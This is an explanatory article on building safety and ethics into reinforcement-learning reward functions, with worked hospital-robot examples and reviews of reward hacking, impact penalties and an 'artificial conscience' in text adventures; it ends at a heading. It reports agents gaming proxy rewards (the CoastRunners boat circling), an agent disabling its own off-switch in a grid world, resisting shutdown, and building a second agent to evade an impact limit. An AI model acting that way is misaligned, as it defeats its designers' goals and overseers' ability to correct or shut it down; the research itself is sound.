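# Safety and ethics in the reward functions of robots, game-playing agents and driving systems

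## What does a reward function ask of an agent, and how can a value be written into it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step, and the reward function is the rule that sets it. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing agents and driving systems. Training pushes the agent only towards behaviour that raises its total reward, so designers who want a machine to be safe and considerate as well as quick have to build those aims into the training. Most do this by subtracting reward for conduct they want to rule out.

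One example is a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, along a corridor where patients and staff are walking. Such robots exist, and *Policy Library CBF* (2026), a study of safety methods for moving machines, models its hospital scenario on systems like Toyota's Potaro.

### Reward, return and Q-value

The robot's state at any moment includes its position, its speed and the positions of the people near it. In each state the robot takes an action, such as speeding up, braking or turning, and one step later it is in a new state and receives a new reward. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy.

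Reward functions in this field can be short. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), a robot moving among people earns 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 for colliding with a human and loses 0.05 for colliding with an obstacle. It also loses a little whenever it comes within 0.2 metres of somebody. Two further terms, with small weights, reward it for getting closer to the goal and penalise fast turning. Both are examples of reward shaping because they guide how the robot travels, while the reward of 1 depends only on whether it arrives.

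The robot's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over one run. Usually later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 5%, which is enough to make a robot hurry even if its reward function contains nothing about speed.

Now suppose the robot has taken four steps out of the pharmacy when a patient comes out of a doorway. It can keep its speed, knock the patient over at step 5 and still reach the ward at step 10. Or it can brake, wait and creep past, which gets it there at step 20. Count only the point for arriving, with γ at 0.95:

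- Fast run: 0.95⁹ × 1 = 0.63
- Slow run: 0.95¹⁹ × 1 = 0.38

By the only measure the robot has, knocking the patient over is the better course. Adding the penalty of 0.5 for hitting a human changes the sums:

- Fast run: 0.63 − 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 0.22
- Slow run: 0.38, as before

The order flips. A penalty of 0.2 would not have flipped it, because the fast run would still be worth 0.47. A designer therefore has to get the size of the penalty right as well as its sign.

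When the patient appears, the robot can compare the returns from that moment on instead of comparing whole runs from the start. Many agents do this with Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Keeping speed has a Q-value of −0.5 + 0.95⁵ = 0.27 and braking has a Q-value of 0.95¹⁵ = 0.46, so the robot brakes. Without the penalty, keeping speed would have a Q-value of 0.77.

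The robot doesn't know these values at first. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the current state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, r is the reward just received, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.1, the first collision lowers the Q-value of keeping speed from 0 to −0.05. With this method, a penalty affects the estimates only after the agent has incurred it. The robot needs many more collisions before the estimate settles, so it should preferably train with simulated patients.

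All of this rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that anything we mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify what goals and purposes must be like for the hypothesis to hold. A designer who writes a value into a reward function assumes that the value meets those conditions.

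### Task reward and normative reward

The point for reaching the ward and the penalty for hitting a patient serve different purposes. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of reward. Environmental reward, or task reward, comes from the agent's surroundings and measures only task performance. Normative reward measures how well an action fits a society's norms. In the paper's example, a robot in a post office earns reward for every form it stamps. It could also help the customers, but it earns no reward for doing so. Separating the two sources lets task designers focus on measuring the task, while the judgement about conduct comes from elsewhere.

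The experiments used a language model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always does the proper thing. The model gives any description of an action two scores, "normative" and "non-normative". The researchers tried three ways of using these scores to train agents that play small text games. The first multiplied the task reward by the normative score. The second multiplied it by the normative score minus the non-normative score, so a bad enough act could turn a gain into a loss. The third, called policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the difference between the scores to re-rank the actions before the agent picked one.

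The games put the task in conflict with good conduct in different ways. In Superhero World, the agent must stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers. An agent trained on task reward alone learned to prefer this violent route. Both multiplying agents learned to avoid it almost entirely without lowering their final scores, and the policy-shaping agent mostly avoided it. Clerk World, set in a post office, was harder. Each time the agent helps or talks to someone, one of the ten forms becomes worthless. The multiplying agents helped almost nobody. The policy-shaping agent helped far more often, but its task score fell to about 40% of the best observed.

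Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation, because helping a customer earns a task reward of zero, and zero multiplied by any score is zero. A multiplier can influence the choice between two ways of earning a reward, as in the bank robbery, but it cannot reward a kind act that has no task reward. To encourage such an act, the designer has to add the value as a separate term or have it act directly on the agent's choice.

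### Where a value can enter

There are at least six places for it, and the delivery robot can illustrate each.

- A penalty subtracts from the reward when something unwanted happens, like the half point for hitting a patient.
- A bonus adds to the reward for conduct worth encouraging, such as making way for a wheelchair.
- The end of the run can carry a value, because a robot whose run stops at the collision never collects the point for arriving.
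- A change to the choice of action leaves the reward as it is and marks down, or removes, the acts that some judge has found wrong.
- A limit on harm caps the expected number of collisions and counts them apart from the reward.
- A ranking of rules puts "hit nobody" above "arrive soon", so that no saving of time can buy a collision.

Ending the run at a collision can be enough to make the slow run the better choice, even without a penalty. If the collision at step 5 ends the run, the fast run is worth 0 and the slow one is still worth 0.38.

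Researchers have used some of these places more than others. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning up to the start of that year and sorted it by the component each paper modifies. They listed 22 papers that modify the reward function, 8 the policy, 3 the value function, 2 the objective function that training optimises, and 4 something else. A few papers appear under more than one heading. The reward function's popularity is understandable, since a designer can add a term to it without changing the learning algorithm, but it isn't evidence that the reward is the best place to encode a value.

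### The parts of a taboo trigger

A severe penalty for hitting a person is an example of what can be called a taboo trigger, which is a detector for a forbidden state or act together with the fixed, severe consequence it sets off. The term is not standard in the field, but it is useful because the detector, the consequence and the timing can each be wrong while the other two are right.

The reward function in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* registers a human collision when the distance between the robot's edge and the nearest human reaches zero. This test depends on telling humans from obstacles. If the delivery robot's training system classifies the patient as an obstacle, the penalty drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the fast run scores 0.59, and the robot again gains by knocking the patient over.

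Detectors are less reliable for values that have no physical measure. The comic-strip classifier's scores, averaged over several wordings, rated "shoot robbers" as more normative (0.324) than non-normative (0.289), and "go south" as more non-normative (0.365) than normative (0.279). Some of the policy-shaping agent's lapses in Superhero World stem from such misjudgements, as Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers often measure a related physical quantity instead. *KinematicRL* (2026), another system for robots among people, uses distance as a practical stand-in for human comfort. That is reasonable in a corridor, but a patient may be uneasy about a robot three metres away and indifferent to one right beside her.

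The consequence of a violation may be a large penalty, the end of the run, a ban on the action or punishment by other agents. Designers often combine these. In *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025), a run ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time, and each ending has its own reward. The designers add an amount to the rewards for the two bad endings that grows with the robot's progress, so that the robot can still learn something about the route from a failed run. As a result, a crash near the goal is penalized less than the same crash near the start.

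The discount factor makes a penalty count for less the later it arrives. The half-point penalty at step 5 lowers the return, measured from the start, by 0.41. If the robot's run lasts a whole shift and the penalty arrives only at step 50, after a nurse has filed a report, it lowers the return by 0.04. The fast delivery then has the higher return again, even though the patient's bruises are the same.

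A consequence can also start before the harm does. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, the penalty for getting too close to a person grows as the gap closes. For a gap of d metres, it is (0.2 − d) × 0.25 / 2 at each step, where 0.25 is the length of a step in seconds. The penalty is 0.0125 at 10 centimetres and never exceeds 0.025. The robot would have to almost touch a person for 20 steps, or five seconds, to lose as much as it does in one collision. This penalty is too mild and gradual to be a taboo trigger, but it gives the robot a reason to keep away before the severe collision penalty applies.

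*EmoBipedNav* (2025), a navigation system for two-legged robots, subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each walking step in which the robot enters anyone's discomfort zone, however many zones it enters. Applying the penalty only once per step is meant to keep the robot from becoming overcautious. With penalties as high as 0.6, the robot intruded less but took longer to arrive. The weights were chosen by trial.

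### Safety and ethics

Safety here means avoiding damage and injury. Ethics means respecting norms and other people's interests, even when nobody would get hurt. A robot that knocks a patient over has failed at safety. Rolling between two people in conversation is bad manners, which is a small failure of ethics.

Designers use rewards and penalties to write both safety and ethics into a reward function. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, surveyed over a hundred works on robots that learn to move among people. They report that every work rewards the robot for arriving and penalizes it for colliding or coming uncomfortably close to people. Some designers also penalize breaking social norms, for example by moving against the flow of pedestrians or crossing the space between people who are interacting. The return adds all these terms together, so losing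 a tenth of a point for rudeness lowers it as much as losing a tenth for scraping a wall.

That makes the two fields hard to separate in practice. Vishwanath and colleagues found that the ethics literature often tests agents on a grid with forbidden squares, and that in many cases they could hardly tell this test from an ordinary safe reinforcement learning exercise. Ethics differs mostly in a step outside the formula, where somebody has to decide which norms count. Most of the papers in their review do not say who did.

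A collision penalty also doesn't cover everything that matters in a hospital. A delivery robot that freezes whenever people come near will avoid many collisions, but *Policy Library CBF* points out that a robot standing in a narrow corridor can block stretchers. A detector that measures only contact would not register this problem. The paper's robot does not learn to make way from reward. Instead, a separate safety mechanism makes it move into a side room until the stretchers have passed.

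## Why does a reward for performance crowd out safety and ethics?

A delivery robot that blocks a stretcher receives no penalty if its reward function counts only arrivals and collisions. This is an example of task-performance bias (called reward bias in some papers), a tendency towards harmful conduct that arises when a reward function measures performance and either leaves out harm or even rewards it. The bias can occur because a harm is missing from the reward function, because the function measures something that usually but not always accompanies good results, or because causing harm makes the task quicker.

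### Harms missing from the reward

Designers know what job they want done, so the task reward is fairly easy to write. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that the rest of the reward is harder to get right, because it has to cover every way the agent could do damage while doing the job. Nobody can list them all, and any consequence the designer leaves out has a reward of zero.

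An agent whose reward function ignores a harm has no reason to avoid it, so it will cause the harm whenever doing so earns slightly more reward. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning that such an agent might cause major disruption around it for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

Suppose a linen trolley stands in the hospital robot's way. Driving around it gets the robot to the ward at step 11. Shoving it into a corner gets the robot there at step 10, but the robot cannot pull the trolley out again. With 1 point for arriving and a discount factor of 0.95, the detour is worth 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 and the shove is worth 0.95⁹ = 0.63, so the robot shoves the trolley to gain 0.03. The designer can add a penalty for moving trolleys, but that penalty would not cover the drip stands, wet floors and sleeping patients that are also in the corridor.

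### Measures that stop tracking the goal

Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that tends to correlate with it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can smooth the flow of human drivers. The true aim is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers.

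Their definition makes this exact. Take a base policy, such as a model of normal human driving, and compare the proxy reward P with the true reward T in the situations that policy meets:

r = E[(P − P̄)/σ_P × (T − T̄)/σ_T]

E is the average over those situations, P̄ and T̄ are the mean rewards, and σ is the standard deviation. The formula gives the ordinary correlation coefficient, r, and P counts as a proxy if r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets less true reward than the base policy did.

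The proxy's correlation with the true goal covers only the situations the base policy meets, and an agent seeking a higher score can reach other situations. For example, ten cars might normally all drive at 22 metres per second. If an agent holds two of them still on a slip road and this lets the other eight drive at 30, the average speed rises to 24. The agent scores better on the proxy, average speed, even though two of the cars never reach their destinations.

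Laidlaw and colleagues studied proxy rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood glucose regulation, and in training language models on human feedback. In each case the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but strong optimisation then pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. Penalising the agent for straying from the situations the base policy would visit reduced the damage in every environment they tested, though this method requires a base policy that already behaves reasonably well.

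Designers can't expect to write a perfect proxy for the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or, as Laidlaw and colleagues note, the proxy merely rescales the true reward. The agent can't learn anything from a constant reward, and a designer who could write a rescaled version of the true reward could use the true reward itself.

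The best-known example of a loophole comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect success in the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

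The boat lost no points for catching fire or crashing, which is the problem of omission again. It circled for a different reason. The targets are a form of reward shaping, and DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Potential-based shaping gives every state a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Without discounting, these additions sum to zero around any closed loop, so a boat that gained points for moving forward along the course and lost as many for going back would have earned nothing by circling.

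The failure in CoastRunners was easy to spot because anyone who watched the boat could see that it wasn't racing. *Correlated Proxies* shows the same pattern in settings where a brief look would not reveal it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) argues that checking whether agents follow the intended goal could help prevent the use of agents that don't.

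### Harm that saves time

Nobody gave the hospital robot a reward for knocking patients over. It gained by doing so in the previous section's example because the collision saved ten steps, and the discount factor turned those steps into reward. If arriving at step T is worth R points, a harmful act that saves k steps raises the return by

R × γᵀ⁻¹ × (γ⁻ᵏ − 1)

If R = 1, T = 20, k = 10 and γ = 0.95, the gain is 0.25. A deadline or a small penalty for every second would have a similar effect.

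The gain grows in proportion to R, while a penalty stays fixed. A penalty of half a point was enough to make the robot brake when arriving was worth 1 point. Suppose the hospital raises the reward for arriving to 2 points to encourage deliveries. The fast run is now worth 0.85, even after the collision penalty, and the slow run is worth 0.75, so the robot goes back to knocking the patient over.

In some games, reaching the goal involves doing harm. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the adventure game *Zork I*, where the player breaks into a house and steals from it. Reaching the kitchen earns game points, but the same moment has a negative moral label.

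### An audit of 25 games

That label comes from *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), a study that checked by hand what game scores reward. The study covers 25 text adventures by Infocom, a 1980s games company whose source code had resurfaced. Graduate and undergraduate students learned Infocom's programming language, then spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of code and marking every line that produces a morally significant event.

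Each mark has a valence (good or bad), a target (the player or others) and a degree from 1 to 3. The students assigned degrees by comparing an event with a list of examples. These are some of the examples for effects on others:

| Degree | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture | Saving a life |
| 2 | Injury, theft, killing an animal | Helping a person altruistically |
| 1 | Trespassing, lying, rudeness | Feeding a piranha |

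A failed attempt counts one degree lower, but never below 1, so theft is a 2 and attempted theft is a 1. An event qualifies for a mark if it would be significant under at least one of five traditions: jurisprudence, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics, ordinary morality or utilitarianism. The labels are *pro tanto*, meaning an act counts as bad if it has a bad side, even if something else might outweigh it.

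The researchers found that the scores depart from ordinary morality in four ways:

- A bad act can earn points. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome manner.
- A bad act can cost nothing, like blowing pepper in a butler's face.
- A good act can earn nothing, like helping an old man.
- Punishments can be out of proportion. One game penalises torture and ruffling leaves equally.

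Hendrycks and colleagues examined walkthroughs, which are step-by-step solutions written by experts to reach the full score quickly. Of the actions that earned reward in these walkthroughs, 17.2% were immoral. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral acts, so an agent would probably have to learn many of these actions to reach a full score. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that agents trained on many games could carry such habits elsewhere. OpenAI's post on CoastRunners had raised a similar concern that an agent trained on racing games, where leaving the road carries little penalty, might conclude that leaving a real road matters little too.

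The figure is easy to overinterpret, however. It ignores how serious each action is, so a lie counts as much as a murder. It also has no comparison group. The researchers say that game rewards create incentives against moral behaviour, but to show this with the walkthroughs they would also need the share of immoral acts among the actions that earned nothing. If that share were also 17.2%, the rewards would be unrelated to morality, which would still be a problem but would not be an incentive to act immorally. The researchers also added the rewards in five of the 25 games themselves, because the originals had no usable score.

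It is also unclear whose morality the labels represent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that norms differ between cultures and change over time. They present the labels as a first look at agents' behaviour and strongly discourage using them in deployed systems. To check consistency, two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios. They agreed on valence and target every time and on degree 95% of the time, but because both used the same rubric, their agreement doesn't show that other people would share its moral judgments.

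People who judged the events in context agreed much less. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns of play that led up to it. The workers considered 81% of them morally significant. They agreed with the original valence 67% of the time, and with valence, target and degree together only 24% of the time. They also did not agree especially well with one another on valence, scoring 0.30 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 17.2% is therefore a rough figure, and it depends on judging acts without their context. It still supports the modest claim that a game's score can't be relied on to exclude harmful acts.

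### A penalty for any large effect

Labelling 25 games took six months, and a hospital has no source code to read. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalising any large impact on the world, so that designers need not list every harm. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ sets the weight given to impact. The paper recommends capping u but not R, because otherwise a large enough success could outweigh any amount of disruption.

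Impact is hard to measure. Comparing the world with how it looked when the agent started gives the agent a reason to stop changes it had nothing to do with. Comparing it with how it would look if the agent had never acted can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so after collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to the one where it did nothing.

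Turner and colleagues proposed a method called attainable utility preservation. It compares each action with doing nothing for one step, and it measures impact by how much the action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals. The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each of them the agent learns Q-values, and the reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

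R is the task reward, ∅ is the action of doing nothing, Qᵢ is the Q-value under auxiliary reward i, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

In the earlier linen trolley example, suppose λ is 0.5 and the two auxiliary goals are reaching the lift and bringing the trolley to the laundry. If the robot waits, the Q-values for these goals are 0.60 and 0.50. An ordinary step forward changes them to 0.63 and 0.48, for a penalty of about 0.01. Wedging the trolley in the corner changes them to 0.63 and 0, for a penalty of 0.13. This is far more than the 0.03 the robot gains by arriving a step earlier, so it drives around the trolley without needing a rule about trolleys.

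The method doesn't seem to need auxiliary goals that fit the task as conveniently as the ones in this example. Turner and colleagues argue that serious damage interferes with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. In a small grid world where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent it. The method failed in another grid, where the agent could disable its own off-switch two steps before shutdown. Comparing only a single step underestimates the effect of disabling the switch. With a discount factor of 0.996 and a single auxiliary reward for staying on, disabling it counts as a change of 1, while the full difference between staying on and being off is 250. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model of the environment to look further ahead.

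### The test in SafeLife

SafeLife, a much larger test, is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns scattered around the grid don't affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from what they would have been without the agent. The test is demanding because the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, concluded that impact measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing worlds.

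Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried it with a single auxiliary reward in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Nothing in this process indicated that green cells matter. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

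| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

Surprisingly, the penalty could raise the task reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect this is because it accidentally works as reward shaping. They also tested a simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. In the tasks with more green cells and with red cells to remove, this prevented more side effects than their own method, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing, because much of the penalty was for changes it hadn't caused.

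These results are encouraging but not very stable. In a separate set of runs on the task with few green cells, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the main test. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards gave worse results, although adding more had helped in the small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. The main comparison also tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When λ was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

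### Objections to impact penalties

This method doesn't penalise doing nothing, so it works only where doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a driver on a motorway, who will probably crash if they do nothing. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the hospital, where a robot that stands still in front of a stretcher has an impact penalty of zero.

The one-step comparison also removes good reasons for an agent to prevent harm it has set in motion. In an example Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the penalty takes future effects into account, the agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it.

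A more basic objection is that the size of an effect is a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for every kilogram of waste. Its controller would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the controller may keep choosing the poisonous reaction until the penalty is high enough to make it shut the plant down. Designers can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect what they care about, but then they must again write down their values.

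*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only changes for the worse, so an agent is not penalised for improving things. In their 2019 paper, however, Turner and colleagues penalised gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more of its abilities than one that does nothing and shuts down. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise the agent for resisting correction in this way.

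The weight λ is also hard to set. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be so narrow that one adjustment takes the agent from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after a violation and lowering it after safe actions. In text games, this substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. The method requires a way to detect violations and a cautious fallback that is actually safe.

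Finally, attainable utility preservation measures the agent's own abilities. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes how an agent could get around a limit on gaining power by building a second agent, because the penalty doesn't count what the second agent can do. The method can also miss more ordinary harms because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, it protects the agent's options, not those of the people around it. If the delivery robot nudges a patient's walking frame out of her reach, she can no longer get out of bed, but the robot's penalty is close to zero because it can still go everywhere it could before and can move the frame back at any time.

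## What does good conduct cost a game-playing agent?

An impact penalty does not depend on whether an act is wrong, so an agent is penalised no more for pushing away a patient's walking frame than for pushing away a chair. Another approach uses something outside the reward function to judge whether each action is wrong before the agent carries it out. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this method, which they call an artificial conscience, in the 25 text adventures whose scores they had audited. They measured how much harm it prevented and how much it reduced the agent's progress.

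### How the artificial conscience works

The plain agent, called CALM, has two parts. A language model reads the latest events in the game and proposes a list of commands, such as "open the window" or "take the lamp". A second network, which learns from the game's points by Q-learning, estimates the Q-value of each command. The agent then draws one command at random, with probabilities that favour high Q-values:

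P(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all proposed commands b. A command with a Q-value 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

The conscience is another language model, RoBERTa-large, which the researchers trained to recognise wrongdoing in short descriptions of everyday acts. It reads a command as a sentence, such as "I take the lamp.", and returns a score m for how immoral the act is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the program subtracts 10 from the Q-value:

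Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10 × 1[m(a) > τ]

The last factor is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is a form of policy shaping, because it leaves the reward unchanged.

Suppose the agent has ten commands to choose from, all with a Q-value of 2, and one of them is a theft. Without the conscience, it steals 10% of the time. If the conscience flags the theft, 10 is subtracted from its Q-value, leaving −8, and the chance falls to about 1 in 200,000. Hendrycks and colleagues say the subtraction effectively bans the act, which is fair, although a large enough expected reward would still outweigh it. If the theft's Q-value started 12 above the others, the agent would steal 45% of the time even with the conscience.

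The researchers set the threshold at 0.39, the level at which the model wrongly flags 10% of harmless commands. To find that level, they generated 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and compared the model's scores with their own moral labels, which a designer would not have for a new game.

### The price in the text adventures

Each agent played every game from five starting points, from the opening to 80% of the way through the walkthrough, with at most 100 commands per run. The immorality score sums the severity of each harm the agent did to others in a run, so one murder counts as much as three lies. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent collected. The researchers also tested a perfect detector, which used the moral labels themselves, and a version that replaced the ban with a 0.5 penalty in the reward.

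| Agent | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Task reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty of 0.5, language model as detector | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, language model as detector | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty of 0.5, perfect detector | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, perfect detector | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the conscience reduced immorality by 64%, but the averages in their table, 3.13 and 1.90, give a reduction of 39%. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for just over half of the total reduction. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by about 26%.

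Good conduct reduced game completion very little. With the conscience, completion fell by 0.04 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since completion rose in some games and fell in others. The ban with a perfect detector removed 96% of the immorality and lowered completion by 0.16 points, or about 4% of the plain agent's progress.

Reducing harm lowered the agent's score so little partly because most of the harm had earned it no points. An agent choosing at random scored 2.75 for immorality, and the plain agent, which had learned to collect points, scored only 14% higher. The plain agent did 0.85 units of harm for each percent of the game it completed, compared with 0.14 for the walkthroughs.

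However, the agents got through less than 4% of the games, and harm may be harder to avoid further on. The walkthroughs take few unnecessary immoral actions and still average 14.12. Their scores vary widely, and the walkthrough for *Deadline* does no harm to others, while the one for *Zork II* scores 37.6. A strict ban might therefore have no effect on progress in *Deadline* but make much of *Zork II* impossible. *Zork I* provides slight evidence of this effect, since breaking into a house earns early points there and the perfect ban cut completion from 5.32% to 2.57%.

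The detector was weak too. It answered 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of everyday moral judgement. Given a random immoral command and a random harmless one from the games, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 is how much a better detector could gain.

### Why the ban did better than the penalty

The ban was only slightly better than the penalty when the language model was the detector, but with a perfect detector, the penalty left almost ten times as much immorality as the ban.

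Much of this depends on how large the penalty and the ban are. In the earlier example of ten commands, each with a Q-value of 2, a fully learned penalty of 0.5 lowers the theft's Q-value to 1.5 and its chance only from 10% to 6.3%. If the theft also earns 5 points, the agent steals 91% of the time with the penalty and less than 0.1% of the time with the ban. The experiment therefore compares a mild penalty with a very strong ban, and a heavier penalty might have closed some of the gap.

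The ban also works from the first command, whereas a penalty has no effect until the agent has incurred it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that agents should not have to learn by trial and error that murder is bad. They found that the agent with the conscience acted immorally less often at every stage of training.

A penalty does have one advantage over a ban. It comes after the act, so it can take account of what happened. "I open the valve." looks harmless, and the conscience would allow it even if the valve flooded a room full of people. A detector that reads the game's next message could detect the drownings, and Q-learning would then lower the value of opening the valve. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a fundamental advantage and suggest combining the two methods. The score of 0.13 also makes the ban look better than it is, because the moral labels belong to events in the game's code,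 and so the perfect detector was in effect using advance information about what each command would lead to.

The researchers also tried the conscience without a threshold, subtracting 10 times the immorality score from every Q-value. Immorality was 2.42 and completion was 3.08%, both worse than with the threshold. Under this rule, a harmless command with a score of 0.2 loses 2 points, so small errors in the detector change how the agent ranks harmless commands.

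Another variant replaced the detector with a model trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, and banned commands that led to low scores. The agent completed more of the games (3.96%), but with an immorality of 2.44. This variant prevented the gravest acts, those of degree 3, better than the original conscience did, reducing their contribution from 0.054 to 0.040. Which detector is better depends on whether the designer cares more about preventing rare, grave acts or frequent, minor ones.

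Ammanabrolu and colleagues intervened a step earlier, in the language model that proposes the commands. Their agent, GALAD, uses a large moral-judgement model called Delphi to rate the example commands from which the proposer learns. The training loss for each example becomes

L = λ × (1 − P(bad)) × L₀

L₀ is the ordinary loss for predicting the command, P(bad) is Delphi's estimate of the probability that the command is bad in its context, and λ is a fixed weight. An example that Delphi rates as almost certainly bad has almost no influence on training, so the proposer seldom learns to suggest such commands. Delphi has 11 billion parameters, and running it at every move would take too much compute, but this method uses it only before the agent starts to play.

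GALAD had a harm score of 1.26, compared with 1.48 for the ban and 2.35 for the plain agent. These scores ignore severity and include harm to the agent itself, so they are not comparable with the immorality scores above. GALAD completed 3.76% of the games, compared with 3.39% for the ban and 3.48% for the plain agent. The paper's abstract claims a 25% reduction in harm compared with other methods. That figure matches the reduction in harm per percent of the games completed, while the harm score itself was 15% lower than the ban's.

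Adding a reward penalty to GALAD reduced completion to 2.45% and raised harm to 1.53, which suggests that learning the game and the norms from one signal interfered with both. When the researchers reversed the training so that the proposer favoured bad commands, harm rose to 2.20 and completion fell to 3.49%. Behaving badly therefore did not help the agent progress, at least at this level of play.

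The ban's effect depended on which commands it had to filter. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained the command proposer on additional game transcripts, completion rose to 3.62%, but harm rose from 1.48 to 2.16, close to the plain agent's score.

### Steering an agent that has already learned

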